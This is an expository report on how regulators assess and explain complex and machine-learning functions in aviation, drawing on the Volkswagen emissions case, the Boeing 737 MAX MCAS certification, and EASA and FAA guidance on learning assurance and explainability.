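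The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to recover. Suppose that an aircraft must stay within 30 metres of its approach path and can drift away from it at 3 metres per second at most. If the monitor and switch take one second to act, the aircraft may drift another 3 metres. If the backup then takes four seconds to bring the drift steadily to zero, the aircraft moves a further

½ × 3 × 4 = 6 metres.

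The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the aircraft is more than 21 metres from the path. This calculation uses the aircraft's motion and the speed of the backup, and is the same whether the complex function is a neural network or an ordinary program.

In exchange, the assessor has to understand the aircraft and the backup very well. For example, the 21-metre limit is wrong if a strong crosswind can push the aircraft sideways at 5 metres per second. The monitor also needs a trustworthy position from a source other than the camera. Some functions are hard to protect this way because they have no safe backup. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again, but at some point after touchdown it no longer can.

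### Following an explanation from sensor to message

A monitor can stop a system without producing an explanation. Several participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted systems to explain their behaviour while running, and one working group developed a design for this. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) presents the design as MAB-EX, short for monitor, analyse, build and explain. In the paper's example, roadworks have narrowed a road and a controller decides which cars may pass. A driver has to stop although the way ahead looks clear.

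1. **Monitor.** A sensor detects that the car is approaching the obstacle. The car registers with the controller, which refuses it entry. The explanation software records these events and the car's lane.
2. **Analyse.** The software checks whether anything needs explaining. Here the engineers have specified that a refusal in this lane does. In other systems, a question from the user or an unusual pattern of behaviour could trigger an explanation.
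3. **Build.** The software looks up the events in a model of the controller's rules. Two rules apply, one forbidding entry while cars are coming the other way and one forbidding it while a priority vehicle is registered. Engineers have attached a short text to each rule.
4. **Explain.** The software joins the texts into a message for the driver, giving the oncoming cars and the priority vehicle as the reasons for the refusal.

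If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software can search back through the recorded events and find that an emergency vehicle has registered.

This system is only a sketch, and whether the message is true would depend on how engineers built it. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest that the controller could run the annotated rules, in which case the message would give the conditions that actually led to the refusal. But the rules could instead exist only in a separate model used for explanations. If engineers then updated the controller but not the model, drivers would get plausible but false explanations. In either design, if a faulty sensor reported a nonexistent car, the driver would get a message about that car.

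Engineers can also draw a tree of possible causes by hand, as researchers have done for underwater vehicles. This requires few changes to the existing system, but covers only the events the engineers thought of. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) instead derives the explanation model from timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's states with clocks attached. All these methods need rules or causes that people can write down, but the runway network has no such rules to annotate.

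### Explanations from a specification

*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) takes explanations directly from a specification. Some developers write requirements as short scenarios in a fixed form: given a certain situation, when something happens, then a certain result follows. To explain a result, the method finds the scenarios that end in it, picks those that best match the circumstances, and turns their conditions into a sentence.

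The case study is a simulated processor based on the open RISC-V design. It can store a 32-bit word only at a memory address divisible by four, and raises an error otherwise. A test program runs without trouble for addresses 0, 12 and 24 but fails for 34. The resulting explanation is that the program used the store-word instruction with address 34, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by four. The method adds a contrast, that address 24 would have worked, and advice to use only multiples of four.

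An engineer could have found this in the manual, but the method might save a lot of time when there are thousands of scenarios. Dominik and Drechsler argue that it also prevents developers from missing a cause, but this is true only of causes in the specification, which they allow to be incomplete. They also acknowledge that the method can explain a particular event only if the implementation follows the specification closely.

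A scenario for division would explain every correct quotient from the Pentium, but no scenario would lead to the wrong quotients caused by its division fault. The lack of an explanation could alert an engineer to the fault, provided that the software reported that it had found none instead of offering the nearest match.

Most research on self-explaining systems is still at an early stage. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and rated the self-explaining approaches among them on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system recognizes when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 5, it can explain everything it has done, will do or might do to everyone concerned. No working system rated above level 2. MAB-EX rated higher, but only as a concept. The review found no accepted standard for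 evaluating self-explanations, and no study of whether they stay stable when conditions change slightly.

None of this work appears to have served as certification evidence, and neither Blumreiter and colleagues nor Dominik and Drechsler claim that it has. Before an assessor could rely on a self-explaining system, the applicant would have to verify the explanations as well as the system. For example, the applicant could feed in artificial sensor events and check that the stated reason changes whenever the actual reason does.

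### Volkswagen's emissions software

An applicant may also have a motive to give a false explanation. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs, and cutting these emissions can lower performance or increase fuel use. Authorities used to measure a car's emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Anyone who knew the schedule could write software to detect the test.

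Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. In a talk transcribed on Amara, an engineer who examined the software in his own Volkswagen describes an "acoustic function" that detected the test from the car's speed, the time since the engine started and other signals. The name suggested a function related to noise, so someone reading a list of functions would have had little reason to suspect it. A later version also used the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 2.8 grams.

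Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and measuring their emissions on the road. They were working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization. According to their 2014 report, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the technology could evidently work. These results led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

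The measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. For about a year, according to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but when the Californian regulator tested them again, emissions had improved only slightly. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat software only after the authorities made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The EPA's notice, issued on 18 September 2015, covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

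US rules already required an explanation that would have revealed Volkswagen's test-detection software. An applicant had to list every device or piece of software that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the emissions controls in response. If one made the controls less effective in normal driving, the applicant had to justify it, for example as necessary to protect the engine from damage. Volkswagen left the test-detection software out of its applications. European law also banned such "defeat devices", but until 2016 the European Union did not require makers to give authorities a detailed account of all their emission control strategies, including the conditions that activate each one.

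The disclosure rule made the omission itself a violation, though it did not prevent the fraud. The authorities made progress once they had independent measurements to check Volkswagen's explanations against, and could refuse approval until the company gave an explanation that fit them. Without the road tests, they would have had no reason to doubt the applications.

Outsiders later found the mechanism in the code. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues searched the software of engine computers for the curves that describe official test schedules. They successfully analysed 924 versions, of which 406 contained a defeat device, according to a summary in jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017). At least one test schedule was active in 333 of these. The other 73 contained the code but had no active schedule, so an assessor would have needed the settings as well as the code to know what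 a car would do. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded in a UC San Diego news release that laboratory testing is "just not enough anymore".

The European Union has since added a road test, which has more varied conditions and is harder for software to recognize. Maximilian Köhl, who also worked on the definition of explainability, describes in the Dagstuhl report how his group wrote the new procedure as a formal specification and generated a monitoring program from it. With inexpensive equipment, the group found signs of a defeat device in an Audi A7, which Audi later confirmed. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* also proposes a seven-step vehicle test, because outsiders still find it hard to evaluate the code. Such tests can expose a suspicious change in behaviour, but the maker may still have to explain whether the change had a legitimate purpose.

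### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

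Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). In both accidents, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA (2022) lists three safety problems with MCAS: it used a single sensor, it could reset and act again, and it had too much power over the stabilizer.

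The FAA asked experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review how the aircraft had gained approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents their findings. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably when it neared a stall, in which the wing loses lift. The extension appeared in revision D of the requirements, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. But Boeing had not updated the safety assessment since revision C, because it considered high speed the critical case.

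The FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, and some of its staff may have received briefings. But the documents Boeing submitted had large gaps.

| What the FAA needed to know | What it received |
|---|---|
| Which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabilizer | Documents that did not make these details clear to technical staff |
| That MCAS now also worked at low speed | Certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment without the change |
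| The assumptions behind the hazard classes | A summary, with the details left in Boeing's internal papers |
| What combinations of failures could do to the whole aircraft | Nothing, because Boeing treated this analysis as internal |
| What pilots would need to learn | A crew manual without MCAS, so the FAA's training board was not fully aware of it |

The hazard information also arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous model. The reviewers believed that if FAA staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. The reviewers thought this analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

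Some of the missing assumptions were weak. Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilots stepped in. At low speed, one activation could move it 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would undo each before the next.

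The probability calculation was questionable too. Boeing classified a false activation as hazardous, which required a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. The probability of a system failure then had to be at most 10⁻⁴. The reviewers thought the factor of 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a safety target.

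Boeing had also analysed two sensors failing together, one giving no reading and the other a false one. Because it had already rated this worst case as catastrophic, it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS, and so missed what a false reading from a single sensor could now do. A simple comparison of the aircraft's two sensors would have exposed the false reading, and Boeing added this comparison when it redesigned MCAS.

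A self-explaining system might have helped the pilots, although its explanation would have been partly wrong. Software like MAB-EX could have reported that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was high. The angle was not high, but the crew would have known which function was moving the stabilizer and which reading to doubt.

The FAA had limited means to find the gaps itself. It had delegated many of its approvals to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated these too. The reviewers accepted delegation in principle but found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who made the decisions.

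News reports blame Boeing more directly than the review does. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the company had withheld key information, while the review mostly describes fragmented, outdated and late documents. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS.

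But much of the information failed to reach the FAA simply because Boeing's engineers saw little reason to draw attention to MCAS. They did not regard it as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. An applicant that misjudges a hazard will probably also misjudge what the assessor needs to know about it. Members of the review therefore recommended that applicants describe every functional change early, however harmless they think it is. In 2020 Congress required applicants to disclose any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and to explain its purpose and how it can fail, even if they consider it safe.

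## What aviation authorities ask to be explained about machine-learning models

When Congress ordered applicants to disclose systems like MCAS, it could assume that the applicant's engineers understood them well enough to explain them. The applicant for the runway detector could disclose every parameter and training image, and an assessor would still not know why the network finds one runway and misses another. Authorities therefore have to ask for something other than disclosure. EASA published the most detailed list of requests in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person who makes every decision. Level 2 systems can act by themselves under the oversight of a person who can override them. The landing aid would be at Level 1 if it only showed the pilots where the runway is, and at Level 2 if the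 autopilot steered by it. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to an individual project. EASA has already done this with several companies' first applications, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

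### The gap in the existing standards

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019. It began with a gap analysis, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), to establish why applicants cannot rely on the existing standards. According to the committee's later slides for the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the problem is that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model, and that its lowest level, which a machine produced, does not trace directly to functional needs. People design conventional software and hardware for other people to read and audit, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements.

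A "frozen" model, one that no longer learns, can be deterministic on suitable hardware, according to a glossary by the aviation news service The Air Current. The runway detector would then report the same position every time it received the same image. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the models that authorities are now considering. The difficulty is that nobody can say beforehand which images the detector will get wrong, and repeating a test on one image doesn't show how it will do on the next.

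### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for tracing the design is "learning assurance". EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the applicant has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with data it has not seen, and stay reliable when conditions vary. Ordinary requirements still apply to the system as a whole. For example, the landing aid might have to report the runway's centreline to within five metres. Below that level, the applicant controls the data, the training and the verification:

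1. Engineers define the operational design domain, such as the sun angles, visibility and runway widths for which the detector must work.
2. They write requirements for the data, collect and label images, and divide them into three sets. They use one for training, one for comparing versions during development, and one only for testing.
3. They train the model and keep a record of the tools and settings.
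4. They measure how well the trained model performs on the test images and how much its output changes when an image changes slightly.
5. They convert the model into a form that can run on the aircraft's processor, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted model on that processor and with the real camera.
7. They go back over the data and the tests to confirm that both were complete.

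EASA calls this process W-shaped because it joins two of the V-shaped diagrams that engineers use for development. In each V, every design step on the way down has a matching check on the way up. One V covers the data and training, and the other covers installing the finished model.

The applicant still has to provide traceability, but of a different kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe documentation that lets an engineer trace a particular version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data. An assessor can use it to find out where the model came from, and an engineer can use it to look for the source of a mistake, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images. The documentation does not explain why any parameter has the value it does.

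Step 7 depends on how finely the engineers divide the operational design domain. One of EASA's anticipated methods is to evaluate performance for all pairs of its parameters. If ten parameters describe a landing approach and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or a manageable 1,125 combinations to cover. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. But a detector that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the markings are worn could pass a test that covers every pair. Covering every combination of three parameters would take 15,000.

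The applicant must also quantify how well the model will perform on new data (objective LM-04). The formula for service records roughly shows what tests alone can support. If the detector finds the runway in all of 30,000 independent test images, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is one in 10,000 images. But consecutive images from one approach are nearly identical. If the 30,000 images come from 100 approaches, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would support a limit of only 3 per cent. Neither limit applies if the approaches in the test set differ from those that the aircraft will fly.

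EASA says that some of its harder objectives do not yet have an anticipated method of compliance for the most critical systems. The highest assurance level it will initially accept is therefore C for models trained on labelled examples and D for models that look for patterns in unlabelled data. An applicant also cannot claim a lower level for a model on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system. If an error in locating the runway could cause a catastrophe, and the landing aid's network therefore needs level A, EASA will not currently accept the application, however well the applicant explains the network.

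### Who needs an explanation, and for what

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. Like Chazette and colleagues' definition, EASA's depends on the audience. It distinguishes end users, such as pilots, from developers, certification authorities and investigators, who need to know much more about the model's inner workings. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are mainly for these other groups. Pilots have a separate set, which requires explanations to be timely and relevant to the task in hand.

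| Objective | What the applicant must do | Possible example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List who needs explanations apart from end users, with their roles and expertise | Developers, assessors and accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | An assessor wants to know whether the network relies on the grass beside the runway |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet these needs | A map of the pixels that most affect the reported position |
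| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output | "97 per cent" with each position |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | A warning when haze is thicker than in the tests |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | An alert when the position jumps 50 metres between two images |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays high enough | An alert when confidence falls below 95 per cent |
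| EXP-08 | Include the monitors' results in the recorded data | A log of all these alerts |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Images, reported positions and the crew's responses |

Under EXP-02, the explanations must serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting bias that remains in the model, and supporting the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last is the most demanding. Coverage measurements help to support such a claim for a custom chip but reveal little about a network, so the applicant needs another way to detect unintended behaviour that the network has learned.

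An explanation can be item-level, describing how the trained model works as a whole, or output-level, describing why it gave a particular result. EASA takes its examples of explanation methods from *CoDANN II*, its joint project with Daedalean, which develops computer vision for aircraft. These methods apply to convolutional networks, which pass small grids of numbers called filters over an image to detect patterns.

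At item level, engineers can display the filters as pictures. Filters in the early layers often respond to simple features such as edges and colours. Engineers can also find or generate images that activate a chosen part of the network most strongly. If one part responds most strongly to pictures of painted threshold markings, they may conclude that it detects such markings.

At the output level, a saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a result. Other methods show how strongly parts of the network responded to the image, or approximate the model's behaviour on similar images, as LIME does. Suppose a detector locates a runway correctly, but the saliency map highlights the mown grass along the runway's edges. The map would be useful even if the detector had passed all its earlier tests, because engineers could then test it at airports with long grass or snow.

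EASA describes these methods as illustrative and expects research to produce better ones. EXP-03 requires the applicant to show that the methods satisfy the needs the applicant has listed, but does not specify how to check that an explanation is true of the model. EASA's definition requires reliable information, so an assessor would have grounds to ask for evidence that the explanation is true of the model. Until there are accepted tests, two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same saliency maps.

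### Confidence signals, monitors and recordings

The last six objectives help people notice when the model is unreliable, so they resemble the safety nets and configuration checks that applicants use with bought-in chips. They do not require anyone to know why the model produced a result.

An accurate confidence signal can be very useful. Suppose the detector misplaces the runway on 100 of 10,000 approaches. The system withholds its result when confidence is low, which happens on 90 of those 100 approaches and on 300 of the others. Pilots then receive a position on 9,610 approaches, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but the landing aid is unavailable on nearly 4 per cent of approaches. The ten remaining errors came with high confidence, so the crew has less reason to question them.

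A figure such as 97 per cent is accurate only if about 97 of every 100 positions given that figure are correct. Engineers can check this on test data, but the result may not hold in conditions unlike those tested. This is one reason for the separate monitor under EXP-05. EASA asks that the monitor check the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, low sun and a wet runway may each be within the permitted range but occur together far more often at a new airport than in the training data.

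The airline uses the recordings under EXP-09 to monitor the safety of its operations, the applicant uses them to check whether the model still performs as expected, and accident investigators use them to reconstruct what happened. For the investigators, EASA anticipates that the recording should be good enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately, and that an airborne system should store it in memory that survives a crash.

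With the recorded images and an exact copy of a deterministic model, investigators could reproduce the model's error, then change the light or remove a shadow and see whether the error disappears. They can rarely do this after an accident that involves a human decision. The amount of data is a practical obstacle. A camera that takes ten uncompressed one-megapixel greyscale images a second produces 36 gigabytes an hour.

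### What learning assurance leaves opaque

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly for neural networks. Explanation methods are supposed to help close this gap, yet EASA also considers explanations impractical without the confidence in a model's performance that learning assurance provides. Learning assurance and explanation therefore partly depend on each other. This is workable if engineers first show by testing that the detector usually finds runways, and then use explanations to look for weaknesses the tests missed. It would be circular if the applicant used good test results to argue that the explanations are right, and the explanations to argue that the tests were sufficient.

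EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the objectives. A separate part of the framework, safety risk mitigation, deals with the remaining risk, which can mean adding protection outside the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expect additional safety measures where nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic. So EASA does not require full transparency for approval, but an applicant who cannot explain the detector may have to give it less authority or a better monitor.

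### Models that the applicant buys

EASA's rules for applicants who buy a commercial off-the-shelf model instead of training one resemble its rules for chips. The applicant first examines what reusing the model would involve (RU-01), including whether the new conditions of use match those the supplier trained it for and whether there is enough documentation. The applicant then analyses the model's functions to confirm that they suit the new system (RU-02), and analyses any functions it will not use and prepares to deactivate them (RU-03).

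Deactivating an unused function is much harder in a model than in a chip. Suppose the applicant buys a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object and needs it only for runways. The applicant's software can discard the other 999 outputs, but the network still performs nearly all the same calculations, and what it learned about rivers and motorways can still influence what it classifies as a runway. A chip's graphics unit usually has its own circuits and perhaps its own switch, whereas a network may use the same parameters for all its functions. The rules for chips also let the applicant show that an unused function is harmless instead of deactivating it, but RU-03 mentions no such alternative.

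The applicant needs its own test images but does not have to assemble a training set. For many objectives about training, it can use the supplier's documents as evidence. If these are inadequate, the objectives apply to the applicant in full. This rule is stricter than the approach to chips, which does not depend on the maker's development records. Compliance may also be impossible, because an applicant cannot control training that somebody else has already done.

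The rule for explanations is more flexible. Under EXP-03, the applicant takes credit for what the supplier has documented and looks for other means of explanation where documentation is missing. If the supplier delivers the model's parameters, the applicant can display filters and produce saliency maps itself. EASA also allows for models delivered as a finished software library, already verified on a particular processor. If the library hides the parameters, the applicant may be able to use only methods that vary the image and observe the result.

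Many developers use transfer learning, in which they take a model trained for one task, keep its early layers, and retrain the rest with their own data. EASA lets applicants reuse explanations of the original model but asks them to add to those explanations for the retrained model. For example, the early layers may still detect edges, while the retrained layers combine those edges in a way that the original model's supplier never examined.

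A model may also need new explanations even if it has not changed. If an applicant wants to use an approved detector at a different airport, EXP-03 applies again, because the model may rely on other features there. If the applicant only moves the detector to a new processor, EASA expects no change under EXP-03, but the objectives for confidence, monitoring and recording apply again. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* examines whether graphics processors, which commonly run neural networks, could comply with the hardware and multicore guidance.

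### EASA's proposals since Issue 02

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover data-driven systems for assistance and human-AI teaming. This is broadly the scope of Issue 02, so the proposed specifications differ from the guidance mainly in legal status.

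The specifications are also general, and would apply across aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will connect them to the existing regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the work list rules on subjects including pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. Aircraft makers won't know exactly which specifications bind them until this second step is complete. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation on the first proposal closed in March, but that by September EASA had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second proposal.

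On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. Its scope is much wider than that of Issue 02 (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts. It also adds Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody involved.

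*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, indicates that EASA has kept its basic approach to explanation, with separate explanations for end users and technical specialists. EASA now calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least establish that the output occurred under conditions for which the applicant tested the model. This is a fair description of what learning assurance offers, but the proxy is much weaker than traceability. A trace from a requirement to a circuit helps explain why the circuit behaves as it does, while the proxy only identifies the relevant tests.

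mefby also reports two changes that would loosen the limits in Issue 02. Applicants could use off-the-shelf models such as large language models, under strict limits on how critical the function is. And where a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The second change would reward a benefit that traditional certification ignores, but it could also let an applicant provide less evidence about a model because the model is useful. A governance board at EASA would decide each case.

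In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed", so Issue 02 remained the latest final version. The paper describes transparency as the information that people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The definition in Issue 02 is more demanding because it refers to how the system produces its results. The paper may have left this out only because it is a short summary for foreign authorities. EASA also suggests that authorities ask which evidence they can review themselves and which may need independent assessment.

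The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on the four-part structure of EASA's framework, because the CAA considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

### The industry standard

Applicants usually show compliance by following an industry standard that the authorities have accepted. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE described its seventh draft in August 2025. That draft covered only models that developers train offline with labelled examples and that stop learning before they enter service. For aircraft, it went no higher than assurance level C, so an applicant whose hazard assessment called for level A or B could not use it. It also left out human factors and information security.

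For air traffic systems, which have their own assurance scales, the draft standard went one level higher than EASA's Issue 02 would initially allow. An applicant could therefore have applied it to a ground system that EASA would not yet accept.

The committee's view of safety differs in emphasis from EASA's. It called safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a model is safe enough if it makes few enough errors of an acceptable size. This definition has the advantage of being measurable. It also fits the limit to level C, because the failure rates permitted at levels A and B are much harder to demonstrate by measurement.

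Even at level C, an average can hide a cluster of errors. If a detector misses one runway in 10,000, most of those misses may occur at a single airport with unusual lighting. The pilots who fly there need to know this, but they cannot learn it from an overall performance figure. Engineers can measure performance separately for each condition they have thought of, but they need something more, perhaps an explanation, to discover the conditions they have not thought of.

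The standard is late. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027. The delay affects EASA, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking.

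### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for gradual progress within the existing rules, beginning with less critical functions and models that no longer learn. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants will have to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The traceability requirement is surprising, because the industry's starting point is that direct traceability is lacking. The second requirement can be met by oversight alone, and a pilot can oversee a runway detector without understanding it.

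The FAA settles the details for each project in an issue paper, a document that records how the applicant will show compliance. The best-documented example is from Collins Aerospace. A Collins employee co-wrote the paper describing it, so the paper presents the applicant's view. Collins developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that requires much more computation. The function is at level D, and pilots can ignore its advice.

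Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, the conditions for its use, and the training data and process, along with test results. They then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that applicants can certify machine learning under the existing process if they supply good supporting data.

That conclusion may not extend to the runway detector. An existing algorithm can calculate cruising altitudes, so engineers can compare the network with it on as many simulated flights as they like. EASA has additional objectives for models that stand in for a more detailed model, including one to establish how accurate the reference is (SU-01). No reference algorithm exists for recognizing a runway in an arbitrary image, so engineers have to get the right answers from surveys and labelled pictures, which are much more expensive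 to collect than simulated flights.

The FAA also has doubts about ARP6983. It thinks that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. At meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the data used for modelling;
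- behaviour, both within the operational design domain and outside it;
- expected error in use;
- a statistical level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs.

An applicant could provide everything on the FAA's list without explaining how the model works. The assessor would learn how often the detector is wrong and how easily a small change in the image disturbs it, but not which features it uses. Still, these are properties of the model that will fly, and the assessor can repeat the measurements. A well-kept record of training is weaker evidence if the resulting model performs badly. EASA's approach gives the assessor more to examine, though some of it, such as the saliency maps, is harder to verify than anything the FAA lists.

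Companies that sell aircraft in both markets may have to satisfy both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make some uses of machine learning too expensive, and they advise applicants to prepare for the stricter requirements on each side. The cost they describe is real, even though their employers would benefit from a single standard.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

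Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe any capabilities for explaining its output, but only where applicable. Article 13 is written for users such as airlines, so it is closer to EASA's objectives for pilots than to those for assessors.

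*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, points out that the Act applies to so many kinds of system that useful general criteria are hard to write. It proposes defining the main categories of information for all high-risk systems. That would help buyers find the accuracy figures, but each industry would still have to decide what accuracy means for its own products.

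The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. As adopted, it set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Neither timetable directly determines when an aircraft maker must comply with Article 13, because the Act does not apply that article directly to certified aircraft. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the requirements for high-risk systems. Notice 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. EASA had already started to match its own objectives to them. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, relate the agency's ethics assessment to several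 articles of the Act, including Article 13. The relevant date for the runway detector is therefore when EASA's own rules take effect.

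## How faithfully explanation methods describe a model

EASA's objectives on explanation leave open how an assessor should find out whether an explanation is true of the model. A saliency map that highlights the painted markings looks right to anyone who knows what a runway is, and it would look just as right if the detector were really using the mown grass. An explanation can count as evidence only if it meets four conditions:

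- It is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the behaviour.
- It is stable, so engineers who repeat the analysis, or change the image in a way that should not matter, get much the same explanation.
- It covers the operational design domain and not just the few images the applicant chose to show.
- The applicant could not have obtained a more flattering explanation by picking another method or setting.

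The bounds on the Pentium's division table meet all four. They follow from the division method, they apply to every cell, and any two engineers who derive them correctly get the same numbers. Explanations of neural networks rarely come close to meeting all four.

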